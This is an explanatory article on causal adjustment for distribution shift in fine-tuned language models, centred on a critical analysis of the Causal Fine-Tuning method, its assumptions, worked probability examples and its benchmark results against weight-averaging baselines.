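# Causal methods for out-of-distribution robustness in fine-tuned language models

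## Distribution shift and causal adjustment explained

Causal methods for out-of-distribution robustness adapt a pretrained language model so that it keeps predicting well when the data change. They draw on causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to distinguish what causes an outcome from what merely tends to occur with it. A typical task is text classification, for which a developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a few thousand labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative.

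Suppose those reviews come from two sites, Amazon and Yelp. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) imagine that 80% of the Amazon reviews are positive and 80% of the Yelp reviews are negative. With equal numbers from each site, the pooled training set has as many positive reviews as negative ones. But any text that reveals the site now predicts the label, and a classifier that labeled reviews positive if they contained the word "Amazon" and negative otherwise would get 80% of the training set right. If the mix then changes so that 40% of Amazon reviews and 60% of Yelp reviews are positive, the same rule is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

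Standard fine-tuning does nothing to discourage that rule. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the general procedure. Training starts from the pretrained weights and repeatedly follows the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) to raise the log-probability of the correct output, summed over the training examples. For a classifier, this amounts to minimising the average loss. Relying on either "Amazon" or "disappointed" lowers the average loss, which doesn't show which word would still work elsewhere.

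The site name is a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the link can break or reverse. The developer will not see the damage when testing on held-out reviews from the same mixture, which are in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same distribution as the training data. The reviews that arrive after the change are out-of-distribution (OOD). Domain generalisation means training a model to do well on domains it has seen no data from. Some approaches, such as invariant risk minimisation, compare several training domains and penalise reliance on what varies between them, but a developer with a single undivided dataset has no separate domains to compare.

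### Why the learned relationship moves

Deleting the site name from every review is not a general remedy, because the cue may not be an identifiable word. It may result from a latent confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the input and the label. For example, easily pleased customers may tend to shop on Amazon. Their temperament would then affect both the wording of the review (more talk of parcels and sellers) and the label, but the dataset does not record temperament.

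A structural causal model makes this precise. In *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets*, Jeong, Tian and Bareinboim (2022) define one as a set of hidden variables, a set of observed variables, a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the hidden variables. The model's causal diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the reviews, the arrows run from the confounder U to the text X, from U to the label Y, and from X to Y. Yu and colleagues assume the last arrow, though it is debatable for star ratings because a reviewer may choose the rating before writing the text.

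The model is useful when someone intervenes in the system. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, represents an intervention by replacing the equation that determines a variable with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. The notation do(x) means setting X to x in this way, so that X's usual causes no longer influence it. This differs from observing that X equals x. For example, a mention of Amazon in a review is normally evidence about the customer who wrote it, but not if someone else inserted the word.

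A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of the label given the text. To find where the trouble arises, Yu and colleagues sum over the values of the hidden variable:

p(y|x) = Σ_u p(y|u,x) p(u|x)

The factor p(y|u,x) describes how the label depends on the text and the confounder together. The factor p(u|x) describes what can be inferred about the confounder from the text, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(x|u) p(u). If the easily pleased customers move from Amazon to Yelp, p(u) stays the same because they are the same people, and p(y|u,x) stays the same because they are still as easily pleased. But p(x|u) changes, which changes p(u|x) and therefore p(y|x). More training data would not help, because even a classifier that had learned the training version of p(y|x) perfectly would be wrong after the move.

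Under do(x) the arrow from U into X is gone. The text then carries no information about U, and p(u) takes the place of p(u|x):

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_u p(y|u,x) p(u)

This expression does not include the link between U and X, so P(y|do(x)) stays the same under a shift that changes only that link. This stability is the reason to use P(y|do(x)) for prediction.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, make the same case with a medical example. A hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is unrecorded, raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers for heart disease at rates that vary between hospitals. A model that conditions on chest pain and aspirin therefore learns the local prescribing pattern and applies it at hospitals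 where it does not hold. Selecting only stable features would leave the model with none. If the model instead treats aspirin as set by intervention, it can use both features. Its prediction is then proportional to P(cancer) times P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin), and neither factor depends on the prescribing policy.

All of this requires that the shift affect only the link into X. If Amazon reviews turn negative because the products got worse, the equation for the label has changed, and P(y|do(x)) changes too.

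### Adjusting for a confounder that nobody recorded

The expression for P(y|do(x)) above is an instance of the back-door formula. A back-door path between X and Y is one that begins with an arrow into X, like X ← U → Y. Pearl proves that a set of variables Z is enough for the adjustment if no member of Z is an effect of X and Z blocks every back-door path. Then

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

An epidemiologist who adjusts for age compares treated and untreated people within each age group, then averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the whole population rather than its share of the people who took the treatment.

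When U is unobserved, the formula can't be used because neither of its factors can be estimated from the data. No other formula for the same three variables solves the problem. Suppose Y = 1 in 80% of the cases with X = 1 and in 30% of the cases with X = 0. Two different models could produce these data. In the first, X acts directly on Y and U has no effect, so setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that Y = 1 by 50 percentage points. In the second, X is a copy of U and only U affects Y, so setting X does not change Y. Pearl calls an effect identifiable when the diagram and the observed distribution together determine a single answer, so the effect of X on Y is not identifiable here.

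His way round the problem is to measure a mediator, a variable M through which X affects Y. M satisfies the front-door criterion if it meets three conditions:

1. M intercepts every directed path from X to Y, so X has no effect on Y except through M.
2. No unblocked back-door path runs from X to M.
3. X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

Front-door adjustment then recovers the effect from X, M and Y alone:

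P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x' P(y|m,x') P(x')

The front-door formula combines two effects that can be identified from the observed data. The first is the effect of X on M. The only back-door path between them is X ← U → Y ← M, which is blocked because two arrows meet at Y and we don't condition on Y, so P(m|do(x)) = P(m|x). The second is the effect of M on Y. Here the back-door path M ← X ← U → Y is open, but X is observed and lies on it, so back-door adjustment with X in the role of Z gives P(y|do(m)) = Σ_x' P(y|m,x') P(x'). The sum uses x' because it runs over every value of X in the population, not just the value x for the input at hand. Multiplying the two effects and summing over m gives the front-door formula, which does not contain U.

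Pearl's three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) contains a diagram in which a set of variables fails the criterion but the formula still gives the right answer, and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) derives the formula from a more general pair of conditions. A method that violates one of Pearl's conditions may therefore still be correct, but its formula needs a different justification.

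Obtaining the causal diagram is harder. Pearl says the basic limitation of his approach is that its results depend on the causal assumptions in the diagram, which observational studies usually cannot test. Jeong and colleagues' algorithm finds a front-door set in polynomial time whenever one exists, but it needs the diagram as input.

For text or images, nobody can supply the causal diagram with confidence. The mediator is not measured either, so researchers have to choose or build one. *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) uses the semantic content of an image, such as an elephant but not the grass it stands on. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, and openly leaves out any confounding of that reasoning so that its diagram fits the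 front-door criterion. Causal Fine-Tuning (CFT), from Yu and colleagues, learns internal features of the model to serve as the mediator. All three methods assume that the mediator meets the front-door criterion, and applying the adjustment formula does not test that assumption.

### A worked example

Pearl's own illustration is smoking, and it lends itself to arithmetic. Let X = 1 mean that a person smokes, M = 1 that there is tar in the lungs, and Y = 1 that the person gets cancer. U = 1 means that the person carries a gene, unobserved, that raises both the craving for nicotine and the risk of cancer. The numbers here are invented:

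- P(U=1) = 0.5, so half the population carries the gene.
- P(X=1|U) = 0.8 for carriers and 0.2 for everyone else.
- P(M=1|X) = 0.9 for smokers and 0.1 for non-smokers.
- P(Y=1|M,U) = 0.2 + 0.4M + 0.3U.

Among smokers, 80% are carriers, so a study would find a cancer rate among them of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.80. If everyone were made to smoke, only half of the smokers would be carriers, and the rate would be 0.2 + 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.71, which is P(Y=1|do(X=1)). The difference of 0.09 comes from the gene, which is more common among people who choose to smoke.

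That calculation used U. An analyst who sees only X, M and Y can still tabulate the cancer rate in four groups, and since half the population smokes, the population average in each row is the plain mean:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| No tar | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Smokers have tar with probability 0.9, so the front-door formula gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.71 without using the gene.

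The figure 0.66 in the table comes from non-smokers with tar in their lungs, who make up 5% of this population. If smoking completely determined who had tar, that cell would be empty. Pearl's definition of identifiability rules this out by requiring a positive distribution, in which every combination of observed values can occur. A neural network that computes the mediator m from its input violates this requirement, because a given text always yields the same m, and the training data never pair that m with a text x' that would not have produced it. Whatever the network outputs for such a pair is extrapolation.

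The link between U and X reverses if doctors start to test for the gene and warn carriers not to smoke, so that carriers smoke at a rate of 0.2 and everyone else at 0.8. The biology does not change. Only 20% of smokers are now carriers, and the observed rate among smokers falls to 0.2 + 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.62. A predictor that learned 0.80 from the training population is off by 0.18, while the causal estimate of 0.71 is off by 0.09. In the training population, however, the causal estimate was the worse predictor, since the ordinary estimate was exact there.

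The ranking depends on how far the link moves:

| Carriers who smoke | Others who smoke | True rate among smokers | Error of the training estimate (0.80) | Error of the causal estimate (0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The two estimates are equally accurate when 65% of carriers and 35% of non-carriers smoke. If the shift is smaller than that, the estimate without causal adjustment predicts better.

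Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) address the general case in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. They point out that, with hidden confounders, an intervention on the inputs can change the distribution of Y given the inputs alone, even though the distribution of Y given both inputs and confounders stays the same. If the interventions can be of any kind and any strength, the causal function has the smallest worst-case error. If the interventions are bounded, the causal function can be too conservative, and other predictors are known to do better for linear models.

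Yu and colleagues defend do(x) on different grounds. They argue that a developer who knows nothing about the new link should make the least committal (maximum-entropy) guess, which is that the text carries no information about U. That guess replaces p(u|x) with p(u) and corresponds to the table row where half of each group smokes. It seems a sensible default for a developer who expects a large shift but can't predict its direction. If the developer expects a small shift, it gives up some accuracy for protection they may not need.

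Correcting the probabilities does not always change a classifier's accuracy, because the classifier outputs only a label. The training estimates are 0.80 for smokers and 0.30 for non-smokers, and the causal estimates are 0.71 and 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier using either set labels every smoker "cancer" and every non-smoker "no cancer", so its accuracy is 75% before the reversal and 57% after it in both cases. The adjustment can raise accuracy only on inputs where it moves the probability across the threshold.

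Experiments on text mostly report thresholded scores of this kind, such as accuracy or F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall). How much a gain in such a score matters depends on how far the baseline fell. Ten points is most of a twelve-point loss but only a fifth of a fifty-point one. The share of the loss recovered accounts for this. It is the method's OOD score minus the baseline's OOD score, divided by the baseline's fall from ID to OOD. If the baseline drops from 90 to 50 and the method scores 60 on the same OOD data, the share is 10/40, or 25%. The share does not reflect any loss in the method's ID performance, so it would be 25% whether the method's ID score was 85 or 90. It is also unstable when the baseline hardly falls, because the divisor is then close to zero.

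### Training a small part of the model

Standard fine-tuning updates every weight, so each task needs a complete new copy of the model. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of parameters and keeps the rest frozen. The small trainable module it adds to the frozen model is called an adapter.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the PEFT method that Hu and colleagues introduced. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

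h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. A constant factor, α/r, scales the added term. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains 4096 × 8 numbers in B and 8 × 4096 in A, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 as many. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two of the attention matrices in each layer adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the stored checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

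After training, the developer can add BA to W once and store the sum, so the model runs as fast as it did before. Adapters that insert extra layers can't be merged this way, and Hu and colleagues found that they slowed GPT-2 medium by 20% to 30% when it processed one short text at a time. LoRA also maintained quality on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The 125-million-parameter model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trainable LoRA parameters, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning in earlier published work.

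Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to save memory and storage, not to resist distribution shift. At rank 8, the update BA can respond to only eight directions in a layer's input, but this doesn't guarantee that it excludes spurious features, since a cue as crude as a site name may need only one direction. LoRA also maximises the same log-probability as full fine-tuning, only over fewer parameters. To make LoRA favour stable features, a causal method has to change the loss, the training examples, or the directions open to B and A. Its gain should be measured against plain LoRA at the same rank, because a comparison with full fine-tuning would mix the effect of the causal step with the effect of training fewer weights.

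## Causal Fine-Tuning: how front-door adjustment is added to a language model

Causal Fine-Tuning (CFT) applies front-door adjustment to a text classifier trained on a single dataset that doesn't record which site or customer each text came from. The first version appeared in October 2024 as Causal Transfer Learning, and Yu and colleagues published the current one at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They demonstrate it on BERT, an older Google language model that represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of 768 numbers.

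CFT computes its mediator by comparing the model before fine-tuning with the model after it.

### Two views of the same text

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the details in *Attuned to Change*, an earlier version of the paper. They start with two identical copies of pretrained BERT, freeze one, and fine-tune every weight of the other with the ordinary classification loss. Each copy summarises a text in the single vector it computes for a marker at the start of the text. The frozen copy's vector is R0 and the fine-tuned copy's is R1.

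If the site name predicts the label, the fine-tuned copy will learn to use it, and CFT does not try to prevent this. It tries to keep only the part of R1 that also appears in R0. A small network reads either vector and outputs a shorter one, C, which has a quarter as many numbers (192 for BERT). With c0 for the network's output on R0 and c1 for its output on R1, the loss is

L_C = E[‖c0 − c1‖²] − H(c0) − H(c1)

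Here E is the average over training texts and H is entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread over their possible values.

The squared distance grows when the two views of a text give different outputs, so it penalises C for carrying anything that only one view contains. The network could minimise this term alone by outputting zero for every text, a useless solution that researchers call collapse. The entropy terms prevent this because a constant output has the lowest possible entropy. H(c0) prevents collapse on the frozen view and H(c1) on the fine-tuned one, though either alone would mostly prevent it on both, since the distance term keeps the two outputs close. Rewarding high entropy also pushes the network to keep as much of the shared information as C can hold.

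This loss does not use the label, so C keeps whatever the two views share, which could include the topic of a review or the site it came from. The frozen copy also encodes the misleading cues. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier trained on R0 alone did much worse once they reversed the cue they had injected, so R0 must encode it. The distance term can remove such a cue from C only to the extent that the two copies encode it differently.

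CFT also represents the raw text with local features, Φ. In *Causal Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Language Models for Robust Test Time Adaptation*, a conference poster by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, these features are computed from the token vectors in the embedding layer of the fine-tuned copy, where BERT has not yet combined each token with its neighbours. The method cuts the text into ten consecutive patches and averages the vectors within each patch, so a 200-token review yields ten averages of 20 tokens each. It then averages the patches with equal weight, and a small network turns the result into a vector of 768 numbers. If the patches are equally long, averaging them gives the same result as averaging all the tokens directly, so Φ depends mostly on which words the text contains and hardly at all on their order.

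### The assumptions

The causal graph behind CFT has more variables than the three-variable diagram of text, label and confounder. The examples in this table are illustrations for the review task:

| Variable | Role in the graph | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Stable direct cause of the label | The opinion that the text expresses |
| Φ | Low-level features that feed into C | The individual words |
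| S0 | Affects only R0 | A quirk of BERT's pretraining |
| S1 | Affects only R1, and changes with the environment | A learned association with the site |
| U_Φ | Hidden cause of both Φ and the label | The customer's temperament |
| U_S | Hidden cause of both Φ and R1 | The kind of product |

Yu and colleagues first assume a functional decomposition, in which R0, R1 and Φ together can stand in for the text. Intervening on raw text has no precise meaning, so they define do(x) as setting R0, R1 and Φ to the values computed from x.

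They next assume that C, S0 and S1 are mutually independent. R0 reflects C and S0, while R1 reflects C and S1, so anything the two views share must come from C. By this definition, a site name that both copies of BERT encode counts as part of C, even if it is an unreliable guide to the label.

The third assumption is that the shift acts only on S1. It seems obvious that a shift could also act on the words themselves, since a change in who shops at Amazon changes which words go with which opinions. Yu and colleagues reply that Φ is defined as the building blocks that stay the same in every environment, so any low-level feature that shifts belongs to S1. They acknowledge that taking Φ from the early layers means assuming that fine-tuning makes only the later layers rely on shortcuts.

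Yu and colleagues' own benchmark results contradict this assumption. If the shift acts only on S1, and S1 affects only R1, then the relationship between Φ and the label can't change, so a classifier that uses only Φ should do equally well in every environment. But when they trained such a classifier, its performance followed the injected cue almost perfectly. They concede that their assumptions don't hold exactly in the experiments, because they inserted the cue directly into the text instead of generating data from their graph.

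The last assumption is that C is a sufficient mediator, so Φ affects the label only through C. The graph allows a hidden confounder between Φ and the label, but none between Φ and C, and none between C and the label except through Φ. Yu and colleagues treat this assumption partly as a definition of C as whatever directly drives the label. But the training loss defines C as whatever the two views share, and the method doesn't guarantee that the two definitions match.

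### What the cited theorem proves

Yu and colleagues rely on *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) for the claim that matching two views recovers C. That paper studies networks that learn from unlabelled images by comparing altered copies of the same picture, such as a cropped copy and a recoloured one.

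Von Kügelgen and colleagues suppose that each image comes from hidden variables of two kinds. The content c is identical in both copies, and the style s may differ between them. A single smooth, invertible function f generates both images:

x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃)

Under further conditions, a network that produces matching outputs for the two copies, while keeping the entropy of those outputs high, recovers the content up to an invertible map. The output may be a scrambled version of the content, but it contains all of the content and none of the style, so a classifier can still learn from it.

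CFT uses R0 and R1 in place of the two altered images. The theorem gives a reason to combine a distance term with entropy terms, but its proof does not automatically apply to BERT. Yu and colleagues assume the required invertibility conditions without showing that they hold. In the image setting, one function produces both copies, and each alteration draws a new style at random. In CFT, two networks with different weights produce R0 and R1, which are both fixed functions of the same text. The theorem also assumes continuous hidden variables, but a review's site is discrete (Amazon or Yelp). Von Kügelgen and colleagues do expect their results to hold more broadly.

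In the theorem, "content" means whatever stays the same between two views, whether or not it causes the label. Colour counts as style in the image setting because a researcher chose alterations that change colour. If every alteration left the background unchanged, the background would count as content.

CFT's independence assumption is stronger than the theorem requires. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow content to influence style, while Yu and colleagues require C to be independent of both S0 and S1.

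### From the assumptions to the formula

Even if C is the only direct cause of the label, a classifier that reads the whole text can still fail under a shift. Φ depends on two hidden causes, the customer's temperament (U_Φ) and the kind of product (U_S). Once a classifier conditions on Φ, any evidence about the product also becomes evidence about the temperament, because the two are competing explanations for the same words. R1 provides evidence about the product, but it also depends on S1, which changes with the environment. The classifier therefore learns to guess the customer's temperament in a way that works only in the training environment.

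CFT aims to replace that guess with the population average. Yu and colleagues derive the formula as follows:

1. P(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(r0, r1, Φ)), by the definition of do(x).
2. This equals P(y|do(r0, r1, Φ, c)), because c is a function of r0 and r1.
3. This equals P(y|do(c)), because C is the only direct route to the label from any of the variables being set.
4. This equals Σ_Φ' P(y|Φ', c) P(Φ'), by back-door adjustment.

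The last step blocks the path C ← Φ ← U_Φ → Y by adjusting for Φ. The paper writes P(Φ') as Σ_x' P(Φ'|x') P(x'), so Φ' can be sampled by drawing a text x' from the data and computing its local features. The formula averages the predictions made by pairing the current review's C with the local features of many other reviews.

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, derived almost the same formula for images. They split an image into low-level signals W, such as patches of blue water, and refined factors Z, such as the shape of a waterbird. Their formula averages P(y|z, w') over the low-level signals of other images. CFT uses Φ in place of W and C in place of Z.

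The outer sum of the classic front-door formula weights each value of the mediator by P(m|x). A network computes a single mediator value c from each text, so P(c|x) is 1 for that value and 0 for every other, and the outer sum reduces to one term. That term is the inner sum, with Φ' in place of the full text x'. CFT computes a back-door adjustment, even though its graph has a front-door structure in which Φ acts on Y through C.

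Using Φ' instead of the full text also eases the extrapolation problem that arises when x alone determines the mediator. Two reviews can have similar average word vectors and still differ in C, though the data must contain enough such pairs for the network to learn P(y|Φ', c). Nguyen and colleagues have a similar term in their formula for images and model it with neural style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another.

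The second step of the derivation is open to question. In the graph the arrows run from C to R0 and R1, so R0 and R1 are effects of C, and forcing an effect to a new value does not change its cause. Pushing down the needle of a thermometer doesn't cool the room. Strictly, setting R0, R1 and Φ would leave C to respond to Φ alone, which gives the full front-door formula with Φ as the treatment:

Σ_c P(c|Φ) Σ_Φ' P(y|Φ', c) P(Φ')

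This version averages over every value of C that occurs with the text's local features. CFT uses the text's own value, which is correct only if intervening on a text also sets its C. That is a reasonable way to think about replacing one review with another, but it adds an assumption about what do(x) means.

### Training and prediction

Yu and colleagues' algorithm processes the training data in small batches. For each text x with label y, it takes these steps:

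1. Draw two other texts with the same label as x.
2. Update the fine-tuned copy of BERT on the first of them, using the classification loss.
3. Pass the second through both copies to get R0 and R1, and use these to update the network for C with the loss L_C.
4. Compute C and Φ for the original text x.
5. Shuffle the Φ vectors within the batch, so that x receives the local features Φ' of another text.
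6. Update the final predictor to output y from C and Φ'.

Drawing texts with the same label keeps the label proportions unchanged while varying the texts the model learns from at each step. Yu and colleagues train all the parts end to end.

After training, the developer can discard the frozen copy, because the network computes C from R1 alone. The final model is the same size as a standard fine-tuned model, plus the small added networks. To classify a text, CFT computes the text's C once, shuffles the Φ vectors of the test batch K = 20 times, averages the 20 predictions and chooses the label with the highest average.

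The prediction for a review can therefore depend on which other reviews are in the batch. A review submitted alone has no other Φ to use. Φ' also comes from the test data, whereas the formula can use the training data. This choice makes no difference if the shift leaves the distribution of Φ unchanged, as Yu and colleagues assume.

### The effect of shuffling during training

The shuffle in the fifth step creates a problem for the argument. P(y|Φ', c) describes how the label varies with C and Φ in texts where the two occur together. To learn it, the predictor has to see each text's C with that text's own Φ. During training it instead sees C and the label from one text and Φ' from another, chosen without regard to the label. The predictor therefore learns from the distribution

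q(y, c, Φ') = P(y, c) P(Φ')

In this distribution, Φ' carries no information about the label once C is known, so the predictor that minimises the classification loss would ignore Φ' and output P(y|c). Averaging its predictions over any number of values of Φ', including 20, would still give P(y|c).

The formula calls for a different quantity, as the smoking example shows. Let tar stand for C and smoking for Φ. Among people with tar, the cancer rate is 0.84 for smokers and 0.66 for non-smokers. Front-door adjustment weights these rates by the two groups' equal shares of the population, which gives 0.75. But nine in ten people with tar are smokers, so the observed rate among people with tar is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.66 ≈ 0.82. A predictor trained on shuffled smoking records can't learn that the rates differ between smokers and non-smokers. It learns 0.82 for everyone with tar, so averaging its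 predictions over the two groups still gives 0.82.

To estimate the formula as derived, the developer would train the predictor on each text's own Φ and shuffle only at prediction time. Mao and colleagues also mix examples during training, but they draw the second image, x', from the same category as the first. This doesn't reproduce the original pairing either, but it keeps x' informative about the label, so the predictor can learn to use it. It also creates the opposite risk, that the network will predict the label from x' alone. Mao and colleagues rely on the network's design to ensure that it uses only the low-level signals from x'.

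This criticism of CFT is an inference from the published algorithm. The 2024 pseudocode and the later version both train the predictor on shuffled features, but an implementation that used each text's own Φ would avoid the problem. A random shuffle also sometimes pairs a text with its own features, about 1 time in 32 for a batch of 32 texts, so the predictor still trains on a few true pairings.

Unlike the ideal predictor, a real network may also still respond to Φ'. Yu and colleagues found that results varied less from run to run under distribution shift when they used more than one shuffle at prediction time, which would not happen if the predictor ignored Φ'. If the network does respond to Φ', then Φ' acts as random noise added to the input, which can make a network more robust but doesn't require a causal graph.

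The argument also implies that a version of CFT that predicts from C alone should perform about as well as the full method. Yu and colleagues tested this version in their ablations and describe it as similar to CFT, though not as good.

Learning P(y|c) does not necessarily make the classifier less robust. In CFT's graph, the shift affects only S1 and, through it, R1, so the joint distribution of C and the label is the same in every environment. P(y|c) is therefore stable, and no other prediction based on C alone has a lower expected log loss. If the graph were correct and the network recovered C perfectly, adjusting for Φ would move the prediction away from P(y|c) without making it more stable.

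The adjustment would help if the shift also changed how the hidden confounder affects the words. P(y|c) would then change between environments while P(y|do(c)) stayed the same. This happens when easily pleased customers move from Amazon to Yelp, but CFT's third assumption excludes it. So if the published algorithm describes the method accurately, most of CFT's advantage over standard fine-tuning should come from how it learns C, and little from the adjustment that gives the method its causal interpretation.

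### The graph as a scaffold

Yu and colleagues use their graph to derive a training objective and do not present it as a literal account of how people write reviews. In the abstract of the 2026 paper, they describe the structural causal model as an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. The arrow from Φ to C, for instance, represents the idea that large-scale properties arise from small-scale ones. They illustrate this with temperature, which summarises the motion of particles and changes when that motion changes.

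Yu and colleagues think that deciding how to measure the graph's variables is harder than accepting the graph itself. They illustrate this with scurvy. Doctors once thought that the acid in lemons and oranges cured it, so they recommended other acidic fruit that contained no vitamin C and gave no protection. Choosing Φ carries the same risk of picking the wrong property. Yu and colleagues leave that choice to the developer, who may know which features of the data are likely to stay stable. They offer the averaged embedding layer as a simple default that could also work for other kinds of model, including image models.

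This reading makes the failed assumptions less damaging, since an objective can work well even when the causal account behind it is only roughly true. It also means that the identification theorem guarantees nothing about a particular fine-tuned model. Yu and colleagues say that data from several environments would make the choice of Φ partly falsifiable, but CFT is designed for developers who have data from only one.

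## Causal Fine-Tuning: what the experiments show

Yu and colleagues tested CFT on Amazon and Yelp reviews after inserting a misleading cue into the text. CFT beat standard fine-tuning by 7 to 11 points of F1 on each of their three benchmarks when the cue reversed. But stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a simple method with no causal component, beat CFT on two of the three.

### The benchmarks

All the experiments use bert-base-uncased, a version of BERT that ignores capitalization. Yu and colleagues train all of its weights, except in one baseline that freezes BERT and trains only a linear classifier on top, so the results do not cover LoRA or other PEFT methods. They draw 5,000 reviews per class for training, setting aside a fifth of these for validation, and 2,000 per class for testing. They train for ten passes through the data with each of five random seeds, drawing a different training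 set each time, and report the average F1 on a fixed test set.

Two of the benchmarks, one with Yelp reviews and one with Amazon reviews, attach a meaningless suffix to the words "the" and "and". For example, "the errors" becomes "thexxxx errors". In training, 90% of the negative reviews get "xxxx" and 10% get "yyyy", while for positive reviews the proportions are reversed. The benchmarks only use reviews in which these two words appear early, so the cue is always near the start.

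The third benchmark mixes reviews from both sites and uses the strings "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy" instead, to imitate a site name that predicts the label. In the example Yu and colleagues print, the string appears three times in a row after each "the", which makes it easy to notice.

The cue agreement rate is the share of examples in which an injected cue appears with the label it was paired with in training. It is 90% in the training set and the ID test, and 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% in the OOD tests. At 50%, the cue gives no information about the label. At 10%, it is as informative as in training, but the label it was paired with in training is now usually wrong. A classifier that used only the cue would have 90% accuracy in the ID test and 10% in the last OOD test, whereas one that ignored the cue would be equally accurate in every test.

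Each run keeps the version of the model that scores best on the validation reviews, where the agreement rate is also 90%. This favours versions that use the cue, but a developer with a single dataset would be in the same position.

### CFT against standard fine-tuning and weight averaging

At 10% agreement, standard fine-tuning loses about half of its ID score on the two suffix benchmarks and more than half on the data-source benchmark:

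| Benchmark | Standard, ID | CFT, ID | Standard, 10% agreement | CFT, 10% agreement | SWA, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, suffix cue | 92.89 | 93.03 | 49.24 | 58.40 | 62.92 |
| Amazon, suffix cue | 92.39 | 92.37 | 49.33 | 56.40 | 59.75 |
| Both sites, data-source cue | 91.39 | 90.59 | 37.78 | 49.22 | 47.41 |

CFT recovers about 21% of the performance loss on Yelp, 16% on Amazon and 21% on the data-source benchmark. On in-distribution data, its largest deficit is 0.8 points. Its advantage grows with the size of the shift. On Yelp, it is 2.3 points at 70% agreement, 4.6 at 50%, 6.8 at 30% and 9.2 at 10%.

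SWA recovers about 31%, 24% and 18% of the loss on the same three benchmarks. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, and people usually keep the weights from a single step. SWA instead averages the weights from several steps into one model of the ordinary size. The average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that this flatness explains why SWA generalises better than standard fine-tuning. SWA uses no information about which features are stable.

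The other baseline, WISE, also averages weights, but it combines the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one:

w = (1 − α) w_pretrained + α w_fine-tuned

WISE averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models to keep some of the pretrained model's generality. Yu and colleagues use the default α of 0.5, which weights the two models equally. On the data-source benchmark, WISE scores 91.34 on ID data and 31.83 at 10% agreement, the latter about six points below standard fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues suspect that WISE is sensitive to α. Another likely reason is that the pretrained model offers little protection from the data-source cue. A linear classifier on frozen BERT scores 87.78 on ID data and 15.26 at 10% agreement, so moving back towards the pretrained weights may strengthen the cue's influence.

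Yu and colleagues also strengthened the injected cue on Amazon by repeating the suffixed word two or three times, and CFT stayed ahead of standard fine-tuning. In runs with scaled-up noise, CFT led SWA at 10% agreement by at most 1.3 points.

### How much the cue still matters after CFT

The five agreement rates may look like five separate tests, but the scores depend almost entirely on two quantities. One is how often the classifier is right when the cue agrees with the label, and the other is how often it is right when the cue conflicts with it. If these shares are A and D, then at agreement rate a the classifier is right on a share

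aA + (1 − a)D

of the reviews. The classes are balanced, so F1 should be close to this share. For standard fine-tuning on Yelp, the scores at 90% and 10% agreement imply that A is about 98% and D about 44%. These values predict a score of 71.1 at 50% agreement, and the reported score is 71.20.

The same calculation for the data-source benchmark gives these estimates:

| Method | Right when the cue agrees | Right when the cue conflicts |
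|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT with a linear classifier | 97% | 6% |
| WISE | 99% | 24% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 98% | 31% |
| SWA | 97% | 42% |
| CFT | 96% | 44% |

When the cue contradicts the text, the CFT model classifies about 54% of reviews correctly on Yelp and about 52% on Amazon. CFT weakens the cue's influence, but it is still far from the stable predictor described in its derivation, which would score the same however often the cue agreed with the text.

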